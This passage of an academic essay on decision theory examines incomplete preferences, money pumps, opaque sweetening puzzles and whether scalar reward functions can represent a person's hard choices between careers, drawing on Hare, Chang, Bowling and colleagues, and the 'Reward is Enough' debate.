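Gustafsson argues about what rationality requires, while the writers Thornley criticises predict how advanced machines will behave. The prediction is harder to defend with a money pump, because if a machine can avoid every loss of this kind by following a rule that never conflicts with its preferences, the threat of exploitation gives it little reason to fill the gaps in them.

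### Do the gaps close anyway?

A person who follows the rule may gradually come to act as if her preferences were complete. At first, the client can't rank B against versions of A with salary scores between about 8.3 and 12.5. If she turns down A at 10 in favour of B, she will refuse any version of A below 10 from then on. If she later turns down A at 11 and then at 12, she will refuse any version below 12. She will then behave almost exactly like someone who has always put a fixed weight of about 0.42 on salary.

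Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and replies that if the client knew about all the offers in advance, she could have planned at the start to take either B or A at 12. Her later refusals only carry out the plan she picked, and she was free to pick the other. Similarly, once a mule that can't rank hay against water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

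Planning doesn't help with options the client had never thought of. When such options appear, the rule can close some gaps, but Petersen proves that however many choices an agent faces, there will always be some sets of options on which it never completes its preferences. If no new options appear, no gaps close.

One critic objected, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the first step. The objection is partly right, because once an agent has settled on a plan, it is as predictable as one with complete preferences. But any choice between unranked options requires settling on one. The preference gap still affects what the agent could have done, because another agent with exactly the same preferences could have planned to take A.

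### Would the agent gain by filling its gaps?

A different argument for completeness is that gaps in preferences cause people to miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which John ranks just below mushroom and David ranks just above pepperoni. They get random offers to exchange their pizza for another and accept only if both prefer the new one.

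John and David, as a pair, prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom even when two swaps would get them pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes, which completes the pair's preferences.

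For example, suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. They then get one offer, either anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy. Their vetoes would block both trades. If they agree to drop the vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, an improvement for both because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If one offer is more common than the other, they can drop each veto at random, with probabilities chosen to keep the chance of anchovy the same.

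Wentworth and Lorell claim that an improvement like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. The small improvement argument has this pattern, so their claim would cover most of the gaps discussed so far. They conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to fill them until their choices maximise a utility function.

The gain in the example is real, but it comes from accepting swaps between unranked options, which the pair can do without ranking them. Suppose the client holds A-minus and knows that she can swap it for B and then swap B for A. If she accepts only swaps to options she prefers, she keeps A-minus. If she plans ahead using Petersen's rule, she will see that A-minus is worse than A and take the first swap. She can then keep B or swap it for A, and she still has no preference between them.

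Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weaknesses. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless someone else designed their preferences. The value of a pizza may also change as the time left for trading runs out. And if John and David have different beliefs about which offers will come, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they might be able to bet with each other instead.

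Wentworth has since returned to the wider dispute in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which concerns a world where each action fully determines the next state and the agent's values concern the state at a final time. A theorem about such a world would count against gaps in preferences only if it didn't assume that the agent can rank all the final states.

Filling the gaps has a practical advantage, since a client with a fixed weight doesn't have to remember what she has turned down. But any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would protect her from the money pump equally well, so avoiding sure losses is no reason for the engineer to choose 0.55 over 0.45.

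### Changing direction at a cost

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang argues that people facing hard choices can sometimes accept a sure loss without making a mistake. Chang describes someone who turns down investment banking for interior design, then leaves design for the same banking job without its year-end bonus. She ends up with a worse job than one she could have had a moment earlier, which Chang calls "normative leakage".

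Chang starts by imagining a world in which one of any two options is always at least as good as the other. People in that world could only discover what they had most reason to do, or toss a coin if the options were tied. Chang thinks people's freedom in hard choices includes changing direction even when they lose something by it.

Chang also uses leakage as an argument against vagueness. If "better career" is merely vague, one of its sharpenings should support both of the client's swaps. But B scores higher than A only at salary weights below 0.5, and A-minus scores higher than B only at weights above about 0.53, so no single weight supports both swaps. Switching weights between swaps would change the meaning of "better". Broome accepts that someone who ends up with the loss must have done something wrong, though he allows that the blame may be spread over the two choices. Chang replies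 that the person may have done nothing wrong.

That is plausible for someone who leaves banking, spends ten years as a designer and then returns to banking on lower pay because she wants a different life. It is much less plausible for a client who knows about both offers in advance and makes both swaps in one afternoon. The swaps lower her salary and don't otherwise change her life.

Chang places two limits on leakage. First, if the client commits to B when she takes it, she may have most reason to keep it and refuse A-minus. Second, leakage is permissible only when the options really are on a par. But the second limit applies to each choice separately, so small losses can add up. Suppose the client swaps A for a version of B with an environment score of 9, then swaps that for A with a salary score of 8, then for B with an environment score of 7.5, and finally for A with a salary score of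 7. She can't rank the two careers in any of these swaps, yet she ends up in her original career with a salary score three points lower. If she had refused any option worse than one she had already turned down, she would have stopped after the first swap.

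## How should such an agent choose when outcomes are uncertain?

The money pumps worked even though the client knew which career each choice would bring. When she doesn't know, preference gaps cause trouble even in a single choice. The usual advice to maximise expected utility doesn't directly apply, because no single utility function represents preferences with gaps. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) sets out a puzzle about what to do instead.

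### Two boxes and a dollar

Suppose someone can't rank two prizes, A and B, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. You toss a fair coin to decide which prize goes in which of two opaque boxes. You then put a dollar in the right-hand box while she watches, and invite her to take one box.

| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take right | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
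| Take left | B | A |

She may take the right box, clearly, but it is less clear whether she has to. Whichever way the coin landed, she doesn't prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left. Yet the right box offers an even chance of A or B, with a dollar added either way, and the left box offers the same chances without the dollar.

### Every acceptable utility function

Hare leans towards a view called *prospectism*. It considers every way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences that keeps the preferences she already has, and permits an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. Whatever utility function *u* results, the right box's lead over the left is

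½[*u*(A and a dollar) − *u*(A)] + ½[*u*(B and a dollar) − *u*(B)].

Both brackets are positive however *u* ranks A against B, because she prefers each prize with a dollar to the same prize without one. The right box therefore has the higher expected utility on every utility function, and prospectism requires her to take it.

The same happens if the boxes hold contracts for the client's two careers and the contract in the right box pays an extra point of salary. Without the extra point, the two careers' scores average 7.5 at every salary weight *w*, so the left box's expected score is 7.5. The right box's expected score is 7.5 + *w*, which is 0.4 to 0.6 points higher over the range of weights she accepts.

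### Deferring to a better-informed self

Hare also describes a rival view, *deferentialism*, on which she may take either box. If she could look inside, she would have no preference between them and could reasonably take the left one. She already knows this, so it seems she may defer to her better-informed self.

Doody explains in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that deferentialism, roughly, lets a person use a different utility function for each way the coin might have landed. If A is in the right box, the client can use a weight of 0.4, which gives B a score of 8 and the better-paid A a score of 7.4. If B is in the right box, she can use 0.6, which gives A a score of 8 and the better-paid B a score of 7.6. The left box then averages 8 and the right box 7.5, although no single weight gives the left box the higher average.

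Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a simpler principle called Competitiveness. It permits an option if, however the world turns out, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. The principle therefore permits choosing either box.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same verdict by considering why people care about expected value. A donor can pay for fifty extra meals a day for homeless people or for an arts programme in a poor school, and the two are on a par. She has to deliver the money in cash, and she knows that one office is to the east and the other to the west, but she can't remember which is which. She sees a man with a heavy suitcase walking east and could give him a lift. Prospectism requires her to drive east. Schoenfield thinks the donor may go either way, because she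 is certain that going east won't produce a better outcome than going west. Schoenfield calls requiring her to go east anyway an "expected-value fetish", since people care about expected value only because they care about value.

Many people feel that the donor should help the traveller. Schoenfield suggests that driving west might show bad character without being impermissible. A small bonus should usually decide such a choice, because the main outcomes might turn out to be equally good. People may also be letting the bonus decide out of habit in this case, even though they know the outcomes are on a par.

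### Is there any reason to take the left box?

Hare's main argument for the right box is that the dollar is a reason to take it and there is no reason to take the left box instead. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Ryan Doody imagines having to explain the choice afterwards. Someone who took the right box can mention the dollar, but someone who took the left box can't defend the choice by saying that it might have contained A, since the right box might have too.

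Bales and colleagues reply that reasons can't be counted item by item like this. In their example, a charity offers you a choice of two boxes after a fire. One holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which is which, with heads putting the casual voucher in the left box. The charity then adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both boxes. You like the combination of the casual voucher and a suit far more than anything else on offer. Each box gives you the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar, but you should take the left box because only that one might hold that combination.

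The example shows that a person has to consider whole outcomes. Hare's argument still holds with this correction, because a half chance of A with a dollar is better than a half chance of A alone, and the same goes for B. A person who follows prospectism also considers whole outcomes, so prospectism can imply that they should choose the left box in the clothing case.

Hare's other argument compares the puzzle with a game that has only one box, containing either A or B. You can take the box with or without a dollar, and obviously you should take the dollar. The two-box game offers the same chances, so if only the chances matter, you should take the right box in that game too.

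Bales and colleagues think the dollar is obviously worth taking in the one-box game because it improves whatever is in the box. They test this by replacing the coin with a die, so that the right box holds A on a six and B otherwise. In the one-box version you should still take the dollar, whatever the odds. In the two-box version, prospectism now permits either box. For the client, the left box scores slightly higher at a weight of 0.6 (about 7.83 to 7.77) and much lower at 0.4. Bales and colleagues find this sensitivity to the odds surprising. But the die makes A much more likely to be in the left box than in the right, which gives someone who puts more weight on salary a new reason to take the left box.

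### The case against deferring

In the newest reply, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson favor taking the dollar. They defend a principle that does not use utility functions. Roughly, if one gamble gives you the same chances of outcomes you like better, you should prefer it. For example, if one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, you should take the first, even though it pays less on tails. Ralf Bader had already argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that the principle also holds when some outcomes can't be compared.

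Francis and Gustafsson show that people can't always defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives you A plus a dollar if a coin lands heads and only A if it lands tails, while another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you won't be once you know how the coin landed. Anyone who defends deference therefore has to explain why a person may defer to her informed self's lack of a preference but not to her informed self's lack of indifference.

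They also argue that the client should be indifferent between the two boxes before anyone adds a bonus. Their argument can use career C, which pays badly and is worse than both A and B. Suppose someone will draw a red, green or blue ball, each equally likely, and the client can hold one of these tickets:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | C | B | A |
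| Ticket 3 | B | C | A |
| Ticket 4 | B | A | C |

Tickets 1 and 2 give the same career on green and swap A with C on the other two colours. She can compare A with C, so she should be indifferent to which colour brings which, and therefore between the tickets. The same reasoning applies to tickets 2 and 3, which only swap B with C, and to tickets 3 and 4, which only swap A with C. If indifference is transitive, she is also indifferent between tickets 1 and 4. These both give C on blue, so she can ignore blue. She is then choosing between A on red with B on green, and B on red with A on green, which is the choice between two boxes with no bonus. If she is indifferent there, she should choose whichever box has an extra point of salary added.

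She never has to compare A with B in this argument. To resist it, she would have to give up transitivity, deny that she can ignore a colour on which both tickets give the same career, or care which of two equally likely colours brings A and which brings C. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory that permits taking the left box because it is never worse violates transitivity. Doody considers the resulting money pump more serious than the one for preference gaps.

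Bales and colleagues also find a stronger version of Competitiveness plausible, on which a person must choose an option that never turns out worse than the alternatives if they can turn out worse than it. This version fails. Francis and Gustafsson consider three gambles, each with equal chances of A, B and A with a dollar. In one state, the first gamble gives A with a dollar and the second gives plain A. In another, the second gives A with a dollar and the third gives plain A. In the third state, the third gives A with a dollar and the first gives plain A. All other comparisons within a state are between unranked outcomes. The principle therefore requires circular preferences among three gambles that offer the same chances.

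### What taking the dollar commits her to

Prospectism also has awkward results. In a version of a case from *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, the client can pay a tenth of a point of salary for the right box, leaving her a bonus of 0.9, or she can roll a die. If she rolls a one, she gets the left box. Otherwise she gets the right box with the full bonus. The expected score is 7.5 + 0.9*w* if she pays and about 7.5 + 0.83*w* if she rolls, so prospectism requires her to pay. But she knows that rolling will probably get her the same career with better pay, and will otherwise get her a career she doesn't rank below the one she would have paid for.

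This case is harder than Hare's because she can now give a reason for the option that prospectism forbids. The principle Francis and Gustafsson defend doesn't by itself require her to pay, since only rolling gives her any chance of the full bonus. However, Doody proves that she must pay if her preferences are transitive, she prefers options that do at least as well in every state and better in some, and she weighs gains against losses in the ordinary way whenever no state involves a gap. She can avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of these principles, but they are hard to give up.

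Career D scores 7.2 at every weight, and the client can't rank it against A or B. But an even chance of A or B scores 7.5 at every weight she accepts, so prospectism requires her to prefer tossing a coin between A and B to taking D, even though she prefers neither A nor B to D. In Hare's puzzle, by contrast, A with a dollar was at least better than plain A, although no toss offered a choice between the two.

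Lederman discusses such a case in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, and she can play a game decided by a coin toss. On heads she trades two marbles for four matchsticks, and on tails she trades two matchsticks for four marbles. She gains one of each on average, but she always gains one thing at the expense of the other, and she can't rank either trade against keeping what she has. Lederman's first reaction was that a preference for the game would be "baseless, and bizarre".

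Lederman became convinced that there is a real puzzle because of a proof that two modest assumptions require Mira to prefer the game. The first is that she values a gamble at its average when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake. The second, called Independence, is that mixing each of two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two she prefers. Lederman develops a theory that gives up Independence, so Mira doesn't have to prefer the game.

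Francis and Gustafsson would allow an agent to prefer a sure option to a gamble without preferring it to any of the gamble's possible outcomes. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between a job paying $100,000 with 55 days and one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the sure job is better on both counts, and someone could sensibly prefer it to the toss. They call it an "overall-ranking fetish" to insist that she must then prefer the sure job to at least one of the other two. The example is persuasive for someone who cares about pay and holidays in themselves and not about how a whole package ranks.

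In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue that the problem is incomparability itself. They show that, given some background assumptions, two plausible principles conflict if some options are incomparable. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. The second is that, when lotteries affect several people, one is better than another if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. Rejecting incomparability would avoid the conflict, but it wouldn't settle how the client should rank A and B.

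Taking the dollar seems right in Hare's puzzle, since the argument from the tickets depends on weaker assumptions than the case for deferring. Preferring the toss to D is more doubtful, because it also depends on using averages to choose when every possible outcome of the toss is unranked against D.

### When chance supplies a reason

If prospectism is correct, a person's reasons can favour a coin toss. The client has no reason to take A over B, so the coin's selection between those two careers is arbitrary. But choosing the toss over D is not arbitrary, because the toss has the better expected score at every weight she accepts. That choice also does not depend on the engineer's default weight. Machines set to 0.45 and 0.55 would both take the box with the bonus, and both would prefer the toss to D.

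The client's reason for preferring the toss to D lasts only until the coin lands. Whether it lands on A or B, she no longer prefers what she has to D. She might therefore swap for D either way, and end up with the career she had turned down in favour of the toss. To get what made the toss worth choosing, she has to decide beforehand to keep the result in at least one of the two cases.

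## What must preferences be like for one reward number to represent them?

An engineer building a machine to choose careers for the client will normally give it a single reward to maximise. That reward ranks every pair of careers, and every gamble between them, whether or not the client does. The ranking can match her preferences only if they meet several conditions, and the best-known ones come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

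### The four axioms

The theorem is about *lotteries*, which give outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too. Bowling and colleagues list four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries, and the others are:

- *Independence.* Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change how the person ranks them.
- *Continuity.* If she takes A to be at least as good as B, and B as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B for her.

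Completeness and transitivity order all lotteries from worst to best, with ties allowed. Continuity gives each position in that order a number. Suppose the client had an exact salary weight of 0.5. Career C, which scores 1 on salary and 5 on environment, would be worth 3, career B would be worth 7.5, and career A, with its salary score raised to 13, would be worth 9. She would find B exactly as good as a 75 percent chance of the better-paid A and a 25 percent chance of C. On a scale where C is 0 and the better-paid A is 1, B therefore gets 0.75.

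Independence requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. This allows a lottery's utility to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function ranks every lottery by this average, called its expected utility. Only the zero and unit of the utility scale can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

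Some ordinary goals rank every pair of options but still break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can do this. Suppose the client wants the highest average salary, provided that the average environment score is at least 5. She prefers a job scoring 6 on salary and 5 on environment to one scoring 10 and 4, because the second job breaks her rule. Now suppose she must choose between two lotteries, each offering an even chance of one of these jobs or a third job that scores 5 on salary and 10 on environment. The lottery with the first job averages 5.5 on salary and 7.5 on environment, and the lottery with the second averages 7.5 and 7. Both satisfy her rule and the second pays more, so her preference reverses, which violates independence.

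Continuity fails for someone who compares jobs by environment first and uses salary only to break ties. She prefers a job scoring 6 on environment to any job scoring 5, however well paid. Now take a lottery between the job scoring 6 and a poorly paid job scoring 5. Any chance of the 6 raises the lottery's average environment score above 5, so she prefers the lottery to a well-paid job scoring 5. With no chance of the 6, she prefers the well-paid job, so no probability makes her indifferent between the two.

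### Adding rewards up over time

A learning agent receives its reward in steps. The four axioms guarantee that such a reward exists, because the reward for each step can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But the agent may have to remember its whole history to calculate that change. Designers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any step *t* and two ways in which things might continue, A and B. The axiom says that putting *t* in front of both continuations multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(*t*) from 0 to 1, and that this factor is the same whatever A and B are. If γ(*t*) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

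- an even chance of *t* followed by A, or of B alone;
- an even chance of *t* followed by B, or of A alone.

Either way the agent has the same chance of going through *t*. It may not care which continuation *t* delays, even if it likes one of them far more.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward *r* and a discount factor γ such that, for every step *t* and every later history *h*,

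*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*).

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

A preference for variety is enough to violate the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a diner will have sorbet or pie tonight and again tomorrow, and wants only to avoid having the same dessert twice. Tomorrow, pie must earn more reward than sorbet if she had sorbet tonight, and less if she had pie. No reward that depends only on the current dessert can meet both conditions, even though her preferences over the four possible sequences are complete. The usual remedy is to include the previous night's dessert in what the agent observes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues had already proved that some tasks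 cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and had given efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and construct a reward if it is. In one type of counterexample from that paper, the right action in one situation depends on the action taken in another. Bowling and colleagues trace this type to a violation of temporal γ-indifference.

### Where the proof needs completeness

The proof that the axioms yield a reward is short:

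1. Use the first four axioms to obtain a utility function *u*, and set its value for an empty history to 0.
2. Let the reward for a step be the utility of a history containing only that step.
3. Apply temporal γ-indifference to a history *h* and the empty history. The agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so *u* gives them equal expected values, and rearranging produces the equation above.

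If the client's preferences leave some options unranked, no single function can represent those preferences, so there is nothing to define the reward from.

Her actual range of weights shows how continuity fails. At a salary weight of 0.6, the lottery between the better-paid A and C matches B when the chance of the better-paid A is about 61 percent. At a weight of 0.4, that chance must be about 96 percent. Between those two percentages, she neither prefers the lottery or B nor is indifferent between them, whereas continuity requires a specific probability at which she is indifferent. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing the reward, which sorts outcomes from worst to best and then searches for each one's break-even probability. The procedure would get stuck at both stages with the client.

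Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that real people often violate the axioms. They reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that their theorem presumes people can express their goals rationally. This is a fair answer to lapses such as misjudging probabilities. But it doesn't address cases where people cannot rank two options unless rationality requires completeness, which the money-pump arguments did not establish.

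### Utility that works in one direction

A single function can be consistent with every preference the client has, even if her preferences have gaps. Aumann (1962) developed a theory of such functions in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. If she prefers one lottery to another, the function gives it a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, it gives them the same. But her preferences can't be inferred from the numbers alone, because one lottery may have a higher number than another either when she prefers it or when there is a gap between them.

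Evren (2012) writes in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that the main merit of a one-way utility is that maximising it always leads to an undominated option. If some available lottery were preferred to the chosen one, it would have had a higher number. A weighted sum can therefore find an option the client has no reason to reject, even in a hard choice. Wang holds that a global reward function presupposes completeness, so any problem a weighted sum could solve is by definition not hard. That is right if solving the problem means reproducing the client's own ranking, but not if it means finding an option she has no reason to reject.

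One-way utilities don't exist for every set of preferences with gaps. Aumann (1964) acknowledged in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under stronger versions of the continuity assumption. The client's preferences meet the first condition. Each career's score changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so if one career is ahead of another at both 0.4 and 0.6, it is ahead everywhere in between. The scores at the two ends of her range therefore determine how she ranks careers.

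### A set of functions that must agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness, calling it "very dubious" whether treating it as valid is appropriate or even convenient (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). They suggested that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never published the details, and Aumann could not see how to work them out.

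Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, supplied one version. They use a set of utility functions instead of one. The person takes lottery *p* to be at least as good as lottery *q* exactly when

E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every function *u* in the set,

where E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected utility of *p*. The client's rule for comparing careers works in much the same way, with one function for each weight she accepts. Unlike a one-way utility, the set determines her preferences completely.

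Such a set exists when preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity. The old form is unsuitable because it requires break-even points. Dubra and colleagues instead require that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first sequence's limit is at least as good as the second's. A person's preferences can meet this condition even if the person cannot rank B against a wide range of lotteries.

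The set is also unique in a sense. Dubra and colleagues prove that any two sets representing the same preferences generate the same functions through mixing, rescaling, adding constants and taking limits. For example, the client's preferences can be represented by the functions for weights 0.4 and 0.6 alone, or by the functions for every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, because each function in between is a mixture of those two.

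Their existence theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and some infinite sets, such as all amounts of money from zero to a fixed maximum. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker continuity axiom is enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but that in any space with more dimensions, some preferences satisfy the axiom and have no such representation. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2025) gives exact conditions for countable sets of outcomes and shows that the same characterisation fails for uncountable sets.

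Only the countable case matters for reward, because an agent with finitely many possible observations and actions has only countably many finite histories. If a set of utility functions represents the client's preferences over lotteries on those histories, the rest of the reward proof works for each function separately. Whenever she is indifferent between two lotteries, every function in the set gives them equal values, so temporal γ-indifference turns each function into a separate reward, all with the same discount factor. Without completeness, she therefore has several rewards, and she prefers one course of action to another only when none of them gives it a lower value.

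### What a single weight adds

Dubra and colleagues also show how to turn a set of functions into a one-way utility by adding them with positive weights. For the client, the simplest version averages the functions for 0.4 and 0.6, which gives the function for 0.5. This function preserves all her preferences and assigns both careers 7.5.

But this score makes A and B tie, and she had denied that they were tied. Any small raise now breaks the tie. A machine maximising this function will recommend A every time if A's salary score is 10.01, and B if it is 9.99. Everywhere else in her unranked range, from about 8.3 to 12.5, the function also adds a strict preference that she lacks. It also adds an exact break-even probability for every lottery.

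Nobody can infer the client's preferences from the reward function alone. A machine with a weight of 0.5 might serve someone who accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.6, someone who accepts 0.2 to 0.8, or someone who is certain of 0.5. The theorem shows only that some choices of function respect the client's preferences, not whether the engineer is justified in making that choice for her.

A weight at the end of her range may not respect all her preferences, depending on how preference is defined. When A's salary score is 12.5, A ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and is ahead at every higher weight. By the definition Dubra and colleagues use, she prefers A, because no function ranks B higher and some rank A higher. A machine set to 0.4 would score the two careers equally and might choose B. Evren's theorem concerns preferences that hold only when every function strictly agrees. By that definition, the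 careers are still unranked at 12.5, and any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 respects all her preferences. An engineer who doesn't know which definition fits her can avoid the problem by choosing a weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Weighted sums are only one kind of scalar

People often criticise scalar rewards for the faults of weighted sums. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. All three are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other option scores higher on one objective without scoring lower on the other. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the options score 10*w*, 10 − 10*w* and 4. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4).

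If the agent instead scores each option by the lower of its two numbers, the options get 0, 0 and 4, so it picks the third. This rule, "maximise the minimum", gives each option a single number, just as a weighted sum does.

Whether the agent ought to want (4, 4) depends on how it treats chances. A fair coin toss between the first two options averages 5 on each objective, which beats 4 on both, so someone who cares only about average scores should toss the coin. Evren allows for a person who can't rank any two of three options but prefers an even lottery over two of them to the third. Someone who accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is in this position with these three options. Evren's refined standard of choice rules out the third option in such a case, even if no coin is available. For the preferences he studies, Evren proves that once lotteries are available, an option is undominated exactly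 when it is best on at least one function in the set. Sen's test and Levi's then agree, and career D fails both.

But the toss always ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10), so someone who wants a balanced result can get one only from (4, 4). She can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms by using the lower of the two numbers as her utility, which gives the toss an expected utility of 0 and (4, 4) a utility of 4. The argument from averages doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't value a lottery by its average on each objective.

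Scoring an agent by the lower of its results on two objectives causes a problem when rewards are added over time. Suppose an agent earns (10, 0) on Monday and (0, 10) on Tuesday. The lower of its two totals is 10, but its lower score each day is 0, so the daily rewards add up to 0. To reward balance over the week, the engineer has to make Tuesday's reward depend on Monday's result. Weighted sums avoid this problem because the result is the same whether the engineer adds across objectives or days first. This makes weighted sums convenient, but it isn't evidence that they describe what people want more accurately.

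A more sophisticated scalar cannot represent the pairs the client is unable to rank either. The lower-number rule, for example, still ranks every pair of options or declares them tied. It would also serve her badly, because it scores career A at 5 whether its salary score is 10 or 13, and so ignores a raise that she definitely prefers.

### "Reward is enough"

Much of this came up in a dispute that began in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their hypothesis is about how intelligence arises, unlike Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which is about what goals are. They treated reward as a single number, which they thought could represent weighted combinations of objectives, tradeoffs over time, and attitudes to risk. They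 saw multi-objective learning as a method for special cases and thought its solutions would not usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is a special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They pointed out that a linear weighting can't reach some efficient tradeoffs, such as (4, 4), and that no scalar can represent some orderings, such as one that puts environment before any amount of salary. They also argued that even if evolution selected for reproduction alone, the animals it produced pursue food, water, company and relief from pain, on different time scales and without a single overriding aim. Finally, they thought that building a general intelligence around one number carried unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

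The point about linear weights is correct but doesn't apply to scalars in general. Their argument from flexibility is stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt at once when priorities change. Suppose the client decides that she no longer accepts a salary weight below 0.52. A machine that has kept the separate scores can recalculate and put A ahead. A machine that learned only totals at a weight of 0.5 has a score of 7.5 for each option and can't recalculate. This is a good reason to keep the objectives separate during learning, however the machine then chooses.

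The two sides disagreed about whether to combine the objectives early or late, and by what formula, but neither defended leaving some options unranked. Vamplew and colleagues want agents that can maximise any measure of utility built from several rewards. Any such measure ranks all the options, and even an ordering that puts the environment first is complete.

Later results partly support each side. Bowling and colleagues report a 2022 proof by Miura that Markov rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than scalar ones. They add that expressing more in this way violates at least one of their axioms, so the result's importance depends on whether those axioms are requirements of rationality. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk also needs a qualification. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation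 enough, it should choose whichever number it didn't get, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues point out that no Markov reward produces that behaviour unless the agent's observations include the first number.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the newest overview, treats rewards as a language for preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ordering. The theorem leaves open some choices that affect what this language can express. For instance, Bowling and colleagues assume that an agent prefers one way of acting to another if, from some point onwards, it always prefers the results, however long the comparison goes back and forth before then. Abel and Ho call this assumption natural but only one option. They also cite work from 2025 on agents that aim to keep a running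 total within a range rather than maximize it, which the standard form of reward doesn't accommodate.

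## Is a fixed exchange rate more arbitrary than judging case by case?

An engineer who sets a machine's salary weight at 0.55 also fixes an exchange rate. One point of salary now makes up for losing about 1.2 points of environment, for this client and for every client after her. The argument that this makes the machine's choices arbitrary runs as follows:

1. Several exchange rates between the objectives are equally defensible.
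2. A scalar reward fixes one of them.
3. In some cases the reasons favour neither option, and the fixed rate decides.
4. The decisions in those cases are therefore arbitrary.

A reward that isn't a weighted sum may use different exchange rates in different cases, but it still determines every tradeoff, so the argument applies to it too.

Goodman, Chang and Eckersley have each made a version of this argument, though none of them calls the resulting tradeoffs arbitrary. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) starts from Chang's view that the options in a hard choice are on a par. Goodman concludes that the single number a learning machine maximises can't represent such a choice, and that fitting a reward to people's decisions may impose consistency "where there is none".

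Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such algorithms and proved that some of the main ones are generally incompatible. Goodman infers that certain definitions are on a par. This doesn't follow, since one definition could be the best even if it is incompatible with the others, but the example makes the first premise plausible.

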